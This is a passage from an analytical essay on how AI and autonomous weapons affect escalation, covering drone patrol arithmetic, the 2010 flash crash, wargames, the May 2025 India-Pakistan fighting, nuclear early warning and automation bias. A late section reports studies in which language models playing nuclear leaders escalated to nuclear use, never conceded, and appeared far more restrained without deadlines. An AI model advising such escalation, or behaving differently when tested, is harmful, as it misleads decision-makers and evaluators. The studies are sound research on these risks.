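People have the most control before the patrols take off and after the shooting stops. A rule that made South's drones wait 30 seconds before firing would give the supervisor a real chance to prevent the first shot, but South would lose more drones if the attack were genuine.

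Even very rare mistakes would add up. Suppose patrols meet 50 times a day and the software wrongly opens fire in one meeting out of 10,000. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 3 per cent in a week and 84 per cent in a year. If a crisis increases the number of meetings tenfold, the weekly chance rises to about 30 per cent, just when both governments are expecting an attack.

### Speed, secrecy and deception

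Commanders may accept very short reaction times because they expect the slower side to lose. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a SIPRI paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer, warns that AI can shorten decisions in this way even when it has no connection to nuclear weapons. But according to a 2020 article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, while missile defences have to react at machine speed, loitering weapons and swarms usually act slowly enough for a person to approve an attack. A patrol drone can also often leave, which isn't an option for a warship that can't outrun a missile. Much of the dangerous speed in patrols therefore comes from rules that commanders could change.

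Neither side can test how its rules will interact with the other's, because both sides keep their rules secret. Suppose that for every shot fired at them, Northern drones fire back 0.8 shots on average and Southern drones fire back 1.5. Each full round of fire multiplies the number of shots by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. After 20 rounds, which take less than two minutes at five seconds each, one shot has grown to about 38 per round. The growth stops only when someone intervenes or the drones run out. If Northern engineers had tested their drones against a simulated enemy that returned one shot for each it received, they would have seen every fight shrink by a fifth each round and concluded that their rules were safe.

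Leaders could make this worse by trying to look tough. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which governments tighten their defence policies during negotiations and program them into millions of border drones. One violation then triggers a response that violates another boundary, and so on.

Because the two sides' figures are multiplied together, one side can prevent a runaway fight alone. If North cut its figure from 0.8 to 0.6, each round would multiply the shots by 0.9 and the fight would die out, even if South changed nothing. This fits the result of a tabletop game that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution ran on encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players concluded that the United States and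 its allies should adopt safety protocols for their drones even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke the agreement.

An enemy could also trick a drone into firing, either by fooling its image recognition or, as Horowitz and colleagues note, by tampering with its training data. South might provoke Northern drones in order to learn the rules they follow or to make North look like the aggressor. A third party that wanted a war could imitate an attack by either side, which Johnson calls catalytic escalation.

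After the shooting, North would have to judge whether South ordered the attack or its drone malfunctioned. South would say that the first shot was a malfunction, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack, so North would learn little from the denial alone. South could support its claim by handing over the drone's records, but many governments would probably refuse because the records would also reveal how their software chooses targets.

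A believable excuse might not help much either. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, gave American national security experts a scenario in which a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more justified when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. This suggests that blaming the software could be a worse apology than blaming an officer.

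### The flash crash

The term "flash war", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the feared effects of AI, comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. American regulators traced the fall to an investor's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume and so sped up its selling. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

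This could happen without any of the programs malfunctioning. Each followed its own rules, and their owners had not tested them together. Deception may also have contributed, since a trader near London later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day and on many others.

During the crash, the Chicago exchange automatically stopped futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades. The comparison fails here because rival militaries have no neutral party to impose a pause, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly notes that market crashes affect only money, while a clash between autonomous weapons could produce violence faster than people can intervene.

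Markets are more fragile in one respect, though. Some trading programs shut down during the crash, which left fewer buyers and pushed prices down further, whereas a drone that shuts down or flies home makes a fight smaller. Militaries could therefore program drones to do this when confused, a safe option that traders did not have, provided they would rather lose some drones than risk a wider battle.

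### Cheaper to send, easier to lose

Autonomous weapons may also make governments more willing to start a confrontation. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that when these weapons replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's troops die, which makes an offensive less politically damaging to launch. They expect evenly matched rivals to fight more low-intensity conflicts, any of which might grow into a larger war.

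One counterargument is that these clashes need not escalate, because leaders can tolerate the loss of a machine. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

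In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this reply on 28 people with military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a similar plane, lost with its crew of four, for the other three.

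None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes regardless of what they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is one in 35. In the discussions, one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," while a colonel on a team that had lost a crew said the gloves were off. In a separate survey experiment, 158 American officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

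This is good evidence that the loss of a crew changes how American officers react, but weaker evidence that drones make a whole crisis safer, because the players faced a script instead of an opponent and responded to only one loss. One of the drone teams threatened to strike if Katunia fired again and planned to escort future drones with fighter jets, which would have put crews in danger at the next encounter. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected no retaliation. He has since argued, according to *The Remote Revolution* from Boston University's Pardee School, that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense.

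In a 2016 survey experiment for CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald measured these opposing effects by asking 259 Americans, recruited online, about a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

| Share of Americans who approved | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the aircraft into disputed territory | 52% | about 42% |
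| Shooting down the rival's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| Shooting down the rival's next aircraft after losing one's own | 23% | 64% |

As a rough comparison, if each percentage is the chance that a government takes that step, the chance that it takes all three is about 9 per cent with drones and 12 per cent with crewed aircraft. Drones make the first two steps more likely, but the overall chance is lower because governments show more restraint after losing a drone.

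Among 263 Indian respondents, support for escalation did not differ significantly between the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft, and Indians were much more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone. If the restraint Americans showed over drones at the third step disappeared, and 64 per cent supported escalation in both cases, the full sequence would be about twice as likely with drones as with crewed aircraft. Indian support for shooting down an aircraft also depended less on whether it had a crew, so the American figures for the second step may not apply to India. The respondents were online volunteers rather than government leaders, but the survey is a reason not to assume that the American results hold in Asia.

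All these experiments also concern the loss of a country's own drone, so they don't measure how a government would react if a rival's drones killed its people.

### RAND's wargame with autonomous systems

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame in which both sides had autonomous weapons and AI advisers. The game was set in a future where China was the strongest power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it.

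The article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move. Japan and the United States held a large exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous mode. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent autonomous aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot some of them down.

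Nobody had died until Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. Wong, who helped design the game, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, caused some casualties and declared victory when the fleets withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

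The Chinese players may have expected uncrewed targets to be safe to attack. Lin-Greenberg's results support that expectation for a single loss, but it proved wrong as losses mounted. China also let machines make many decisions while its submarine carried people. RAND considered this the most dangerous combination, because machines can act before anyone understands the situation and the resulting deaths create pressure to retaliate. It thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. The American and Japanese side used this arrangement, but it also let China set the pace.

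RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. The move-by-move account suggests that confusion and human choices mattered at least as much, since people decided to sink the submarine after considering what China had done. RAND also ran no matching game without autonomous systems, so nobody can tell whether the same players would have escalated as far without them. Players also changed their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve. RAND expects machines to be particularly poor at recognising signals of de-escalation, so a state that signals resolve by handing control to its weapons may also make it harder for its rival to back down.

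### The drone exchange of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and each sent many drones into the other's territory. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps, and Pakistan shot down several Indian fighter jets. India later admitted losing aircraft but did not say how many.

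Drones became prominent after these losses. India used Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions against air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. Pakistan said on 8 May that it had brought down 25 of them. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places the following night, many of them apparently to probe Indian air defences. It said the wreckage suggested they were Turkish-made Songars. Pakistan initially denied attacking.

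The weapons ranged from remotely piloted to partly autonomous. An operator flies the Songar, while a Harop can home in on a radar's signals by itself, or an operator can guide it by video and call off the attack. Neither government has published how often its weapons chose their own targets. Automation probably mattered more in defence. India gave much of the credit for its air defence to Akashteer, a network that combines radar data and helps assign targets to guns and missiles.

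The fighting escalated over several days. Early on 10 May, India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including the one at Rawalpindi. Pakistan attacked Indian bases with missiles and drones. That afternoon the senior operations officers of the two armies spoke by telephone and agreed to stop. The United States claimed to have brokered the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two sides had arranged it directly.

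Both countries lost many drones without treating any single loss as a reason for a larger war, which supports Lin-Greenberg's argument. But drone attacks did not have the same calming effect. India presented its strikes on the air bases as a response to Pakistani attacks that included drones. Drones also let both governments extend the fighting along most of the border without risking more pilots, as the lower-threshold argument predicts. It is impossible to know whether, without drones, they would have stopped sooner or turned to missiles sooner.

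The conflict offers limited evidence about autonomous weapons. Governments chose the targets and had hours or days between the main steps. Nothing in the public record suggests that a machine's mistake caused any of those steps. A telephone call could end the fighting because both militaries could still stop their weapons.

### The missile that nobody ordered

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said it tracked the missile for almost four minutes in Pakistani airspace before the missile crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres from the border. The crash damaged property but killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India took two days to admit publicly that the missile was its own. It first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, but later dismissed three air force officers for failing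 to follow procedures.

The missile did not choose its target, so the accident is weak evidence about the reliability of AI. But before India offered any explanation, Pakistan had to consider whether anyone had ordered the attack, and an autonomous weapon's first shot would raise the same question. Pakistan reacted with restraint.

The timing made a harmless explanation much easier to believe. Suppose that on a quiet day the chance of an accidental launch is one in 10,000 and the chance of a deliberate launch is one in 100,000. A missile that arrives that day is about 91 per cent likely to have been launched by accident. If a crisis raises the chance of a deliberate launch to one in 100 and the chance of an accident stays the same, the missile is about 99 per cent likely to be an attack.

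In May 2025, India deliberately fired at Rawalpindi the same type of missile it had launched by accident in 2022. Another accidental launch that week would have been far harder to recognise as a mistake than the first. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that proximity could make India and Pakistan reluctant to use nuclear weapons, because fallout might reach their own territory, but it also leaves them less time to decide.

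Neither case involved a clash that autonomous weapons started. Researchers could study such a clash fairly cheaply by repeating Lin-Greenberg's wargame with a different variable. Every team would lose the same crewed aircraft, but some would learn that a Katunian officer had fired the missile and others that an autonomous battery had fired it by mistake. Giving Indian, Pakistani and Chinese officers the same scenario would also show whether the American teams' restraint is typical.

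## AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

When India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile in 2022, Pakistan's military only had to interpret a real launch. Warning systems can also produce false alarms. AI may make these rarer, but it may also make officers slower to doubt them.

### From the sensor to the leader

Responding to a missile attack involves five steps: detection, assessment, advice, decision and order. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, once it rises above their horizon. Officers then assess whether the readings show an attack, a test, a space launch or a fault. Senior commanders advise the leader, the leader decides, and any order to fire goes out to the missile crews. Each step takes some of the missile's 20 to 40 minutes of flight.

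So far, work on AI has concentrated on detection and assessment. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated, with machines tracking possible launches and people interpreting them. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other proposals would compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or search sensor readings for signs of broken equipment. The Pentagon also plans software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss.

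Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Language models could still spread from those uses to advising on nuclear decisions. The strategist Kenneth Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but militaries already use such models to advise human planners.

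Most nuclear states have pledged that humans will make the decision to launch. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* points out that people have historically also checked the warning data. A government could keep its pledge while handing much of that checking to software.

### No real attacks to learn from

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile at another country. Engineers can train warning software on test flights, space launches and simulated attacks, but they cannot know how closely a simulation resembles a real attack by an enemy who is also jamming radars and hacking networks. Software can therefore learn to recognise a missile more easily than a nuclear attack, and nobody can measure how often it would miss an attack.

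Officials' beliefs can bias a warning system, as happened with VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise.

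### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a warning system checks once a day for an attack. It detects 99 per cent of real attacks (its sensitivity). It raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without an attack, or about once every 2.7 years. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the prior, or how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded.

If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is 1 in 100,000, ten million such days would include 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

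Now suppose a crisis has raised the prior to 1 in 100. Ten million days would include 100,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 99,000, and there would be 9,900 false alarms. About 91 per cent of alarms would be real. In general, for sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and prior *π*,

chance that an alarm is real = *sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

The machine is as accurate in the crisis as in peacetime, and its false alarms are just as frequent, but a leader now has good reason to believe them. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by *s*/*f*, which is 990 here, whatever the odds were before. One alarm is therefore enough to reach the first section's 50 per cent threshold for firing if the prior probability of an attack is above about 1 in 1,000. If better sensors lowered the threshold to nine per cent, a prior of about 1 in 10,000 would be enough.

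The prior is also a guess about a rival's intentions, made by frightened people. If the true chance of attack is still 1 in 100,000 but the leader believes it is 1 in 100, the leader will be 91 per cent sure that an alarm is real when it is 99 per cent likely to be false. A program like VRYAN could cause this mistake even if the satellites were working properly.

A crisis may raise the false-alarm rate too, because the rival is dispersing launchers, holding exercises and perhaps interfering with sensors. If the rate rises tenfold, to 1 per cent, an alarm has only a 50 per cent chance of being real, even with a prior of 1 in 100. Officers who rely on the peacetime rate would put that chance at 91 per cent.

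### Checking with a second sensor

A second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first one's, changes the result a great deal.

| Reading | Chance of a real attack on a quiet day | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone raises an alarm | 1% | 91% |
| First raises an alarm, second detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Both raise an alarm | 91% | 99.99% |

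The middle row resembles the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether the warning was real. According to a 2024 article in War on the Rocks, he suspected a malfunction because the number of missiles was suspiciously low and the early-warning radars, his second sensor, had not picked them up. He correctly reported a malfunction. Recognising that the number was suspicious required some knowledge of nuclear strategy, because an attacker hoping to disarm the Soviet Union would be unlikely to begin with a handful of missiles. Software trained to recognise rocket exhaust would not take this into account unless someone designed it to.

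Checking a satellite warning against radar takes time, because a radar's failure to detect a missile means little until the missile should have come into view. The radar's errors must also be independent of the satellite's. If one in ten of the satellite's false alarms comes from a fault that also affects the radar, the chance that a double alarm is real on a quiet day falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. AI could introduce such a fault if one program interprets the data from both sensors, because a bug or a hacker in that program can make both appear to show an attack even when the sensors are working properly.

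### The case for better warning

Even so, the same arithmetic is a strong argument for improving the sensors and the software that interprets their data. If the estimated chance of an attack in a crisis is 1 in 100 before checking the system, and the system detects nothing, the chance that one is under way falls to about 1 in 10,000. A reliable warning system therefore gives a frightened government good evidence, almost every day, that it can wait, when it would otherwise have only its fears and its guesses about the enemy.

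Schwartz and Horowitz describe the optimists' view that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, because it can process far more data than people can under pressure. It could also save time. If a missile will arrive in 30 minutes and software cuts the assessment from six minutes to two, the leader gains four minutes, which may be long enough for radars to confirm or contradict the satellite data. That time is lost if commanders use the faster assessment to demand an earlier decision.

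Reducing false alarms also has a drawback. If engineers cut the rate tenfold, to 0.01 per cent, a false alarm would occur about once every 27 years, and most officers would never see one in their careers. In a crisis with a prior of 1 in 100, an alarm would be 99 per cent likely to be real, so the leader would have even less reason to doubt a false one. The lower rate is still an improvement on balance, provided that the people checking the alarms stay as alert as before, because the leader would face a tenth as many false alarms.

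### Automation bias

Duty officers may not catch a false warning because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who simply agrees with the screen provides no independent check on the warning system.

Suppose the original system produces a false alarm once every 1,000 days, and officers catch nine in ten of them. A false alarm then reaches the leader once every 10,000 days. New software reduces false alarms to one every 5,000 days, but the officers come to trust it and catch only half of them. False alarms still reach the leader once every 10,000 days, as often as before.

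Experiments suggest that people over-trust machines in this way, though not uniformly. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a test in which 9,000 adults in nine countries performed an identification task with help from people or AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course may therefore not make operators sceptical.

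*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, comes closer to the nuclear case. It describes an experiment in which participants faced a situation like Petrov's, with an AI system supporting their decision. The experiment found evidence of automation bias in both people and language models. Survey participants lack an officer's training, but also an officer's fear of ignoring a real attack, so it is hard to say whether officers would show more or less bias.

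The United States used AI to help identify targets in its 2026 war against Iran, and on 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites the attack to show the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. A nuclear warning officer would have less time to verify that intelligence.

### Perimeter and automated retaliation

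A state can also automate part of the launch decision. Once operators had switched on the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the country's leaders. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

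Perimeter therefore left the last step to a person, and its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. It also required a nuclear explosion, so a false satellite alarm like the one in 1983 could not have set it off, which made it much safer than a system that fires on a warning alone. But the officer in the bunker would have had little means of checking whether the system was right, and a nuclear accident during a communications failure might have met both its conditions.

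The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs an automated system of its own, because stealthy and hypersonic weapons leave leaders less time to respond. Their argument is about deterring an attack, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz studied whether a state could use automation to achieve its aims while attacking another state.

### Would an automated threat work?

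An aggressor's nuclear threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would bring retaliation. Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a game of chicken, in which a driver throws away the steering wheel to convince the other driver that he cannot swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Respondents first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat from Putin to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, with either Putin or an AI system controlling the launch. In the first study, the share who thought Russian nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35 per cent after the vague warning to 56 per cent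 after the explicit threat. Support for using the missiles or aircraft anyway fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 British adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 British adults, February 2024 | 117 British MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No significant difference |
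| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

The first study told respondents that a computer would "make the final decision". The second study dropped this phrase because a real system would probably have an override, and the effect on willingness to cross the line became too uncertain to support a conclusion. The MPs also read the version without the phrase. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer was in control, yet were less willing to cross the line when it was the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

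The research appeared in a journal as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). In an August 2026 account, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The first study found both effects, but each later study found only one. The MPs' opposition to crossing the line changed by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. These results are reasonable evidence that automation can strengthen a threat slightly, but weak evidence that it would decide a crisis.

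The scenario, in which British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was switched on, also strongly favoured the threat. A real government would have to prove that without revealing how to disable the system. It would also be at risk from its own system. At the false-alarm rate used above, a system that fired automatically on every alarm would have a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake within a month, and 31 per cent within a year. The experiments measured how a target might react to such a threat, but a leader who cared about surviving might never make it.

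### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

How language models behave in a crisis matters if they advise leaders, even when a person makes every decision. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

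Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. A safety test without time pressure could therefore have made it look far more restrained than it was.

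The rules explain some of this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won outright. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, which means that *t* is above 2 in the first section's game. Nuclear moves also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an "accident", which always replaced the chosen action with a more violent one. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, and Gemini deliberately chose the third. The 95 per cent figure for tactical use may also include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because it counts every action above a set rung on the escalation ladder, and two of those higher rungs are threats.

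In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) raise the broader objection that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models yields data only about language models. They also think the models' escalation was predictable from their training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war.

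No later study has repeated Payne's games exactly, but two published in August 2026 test parts of the result. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 written crises, varied the country each model was advising, and asked every question five times. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. Nuclear threats appeared in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

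Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent arises because the lower figure comes from asking once and the higher one from playing a whole game. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both players. If each move carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models chosen, the scoring, the accidents and how the models provoked one another.

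Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the option to attack an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When the attacker was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five models launched in most runs regardless of language. In a further test with a single English prompt, Claude's launch rate rose to 93 per cent when it was also instructed to reason in English, but was 37 per cent when it was instructed to reason in Japanese. The language of reasoning has no bearing on strategy, so a difference this large makes it hard to attribute a settled view of nuclear war to the model.

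Simulations like these can show how a model's advice changes with deadlines, wording and language. They cannot predict what Xi Jinping or Narendra Modi would do, because a model has no country to lose and did not live through the events that shaped these leaders. Results from human players would be a useful check. Payne cites an earlier study in which models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports more agreement. In both AI simulations and human tabletop exercises, nuclear use was most plausible when a state faced conventional defeat but its survival was not yet at stake. However, human games are also simulations, and there is no real nuclear war to compare either kind with.

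The findings apply more directly to leaders who take a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, with India among the lowest. Some of this variation may reflect real doctrine, since a quarter of the sampled answers for China cited its no-first-use pledge. The models' inconsistency is harder to defend. On 24 per cent of the crisis questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some of its five answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asked only once would see a single recommendation, with reasons, and no sign that asking again might have reversed it.

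## How states respond when they doubt their second strike

A government that fears losing its nuclear forces in a first strike can automate warning or launch, but it also has other options. Its choice depends on what it believes about its rival's sensors, which the rival keeps secret. If it thinks its missiles are easy to find, it will behave much the same way whether or not it is right.

### Real and perceived vulnerability

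Suppose North has only a five per cent chance of disarming South, and knows it. In the game from the first section, *t* is then 1.1, and North would strike first only if it put the chance of a Southern attack above 47 per cent. But South believes that new software has raised North's chance of success to 45 per cent, which would make *t* 1.9 and lower the threshold to nine per cent. After a border clash, North thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that South will attack. That is well below North's actual threshold, so it still has no reason to strike. But if South guesses the 15 per cent figure correctly, it will expect North to strike, because 15 per cent is above the threshold South believes North has. South may then decide to fire first, even if the software doesn't work.

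In a 2018 report for the Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng similarly argued that AI can do harm by making a state's retaliation less credible, even if the state can still retaliate. Saalman (2026) summarises their reasoning in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. American work on tracking mobile launchers makes China and Russia worry about their own forces, while stealthy uncrewed weapons give an attacker less risky ways to strike. Leaders then feel more pressure to strike first, or build more dangerous weapons to make up for weaker deterrence. The resulting arms race could force states to deploy unsafe AI, and leaders could end up having to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

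Chen and Zhu also thought that better reconnaissance can give more reliable information to governments that distrust each other, and that AI could help inspectors verify disarmament. In their view, states could partly solve the instability, for example by building stronger silos. Each step of their argument is plausible, but they do not measure how far any government's confidence has fallen. Saalman points out that Chinese work on this subject draws on Western writing, so agreement between Chinese and American analysts is weaker evidence than it looks.

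Other evidence suggests that governments worry even about weapons that haven't been proven able to disarm them. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *降低核交缠的风险* (*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*), reported that China and Russia both saw advanced American non-nuclear weapons and missile defences as threats to their deterrents. The Indian analyst Manpreet Sethi warns that merely believing a rival leads in AI could push a state towards pre-emption. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, quotes a 2018 RAND report by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who feared AI that "works just well enough to feed uncertainty".

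Uncertainty about how many weapons would survive an attack restrains the attacker as well as worrying the owner. If anywhere from 5 to 40 of a state's 100 launchers might survive, a cautious attacker assumes 40 and holds back, while a cautious owner assumes 5 and builds more missiles. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Most presidents would probably hesitate. In peacetime, doubt about survivability is therefore more likely to lead to an arms race than to a deliberate attack. The owner's fear that only 5 launchers would survive becomes more dangerous in a crisis.

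### Safer and riskier ways to protect retaliation

A response is generally safer if it lets a leader wait when the evidence of an attack is unclear. The first four responses in the table are more likely to lead to error or provoke the rival than the last four.

| Response | How it protects retaliation | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads | More survive the same attack | The rival fears a stronger first strike and builds more too |
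| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | A false alarm starts a war |
| Delegated launch authority | Officers can retaliate if the leadership is dead | An officer fires by mistake or without good reason |
| Automated retaliation | An order goes out even if nobody is left to give it | A software fault or a hacker triggers it |
| Decoys and AI-assisted concealment | The attacker wastes weapons or cannot find targets | The rival underestimates the force and attacks |
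| Dispersal | One strike cannot destroy many launchers | A sudden dispersal looks like preparation for war |
| Quieter submarines | More of the fleet stays hidden at sea | They take years to build |
| Hardened communications | Orders still get through after an attack | The rival may find a weakness the owner missed |

A state with 100 single-warhead missiles might expect 20 to survive an attack. If better enemy sensors cut each missile's chance of survival from 20 to 5 per cent, the state would need 400 missiles to expect 20 survivors again. Its rival would see a force four times as large, which could also attack the rival's own launchers. If the state instead used decoys to restore the 20 per cent chance, it could expect 20 survivors without adding a warhead.

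Delegating launch authority means more people could make a terrible mistake. If ten commanders each have a one in 1,000 chance of firing wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about one per cent. Hardened communications are a safer response to the same fear, because a leader who expects orders to get through after an attack has less reason to delegate them beforehand.

Uncrewed bombers or submarines with nuclear weapons are harder to classify. Horowitz notes that they could stay out for months or longer, which might help a state with few weapons protect some of them. But nobody on board could use judgement if something went wrong in a crisis. They would be much less dangerous if they could not fire without a fresh order from a person, though that order would have to reach them.

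### Why a nervous state might gamble on AI

Horowitz gives the most developed account of which states will choose the riskier responses. He starts with early periods of hype, when people expect too much of a technology. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews relied too heavily on a system for telling friend from foe and shot down friendly aircraft. The same overconfidence would be far more dangerous in a nuclear warning centre or in planning a first strike.

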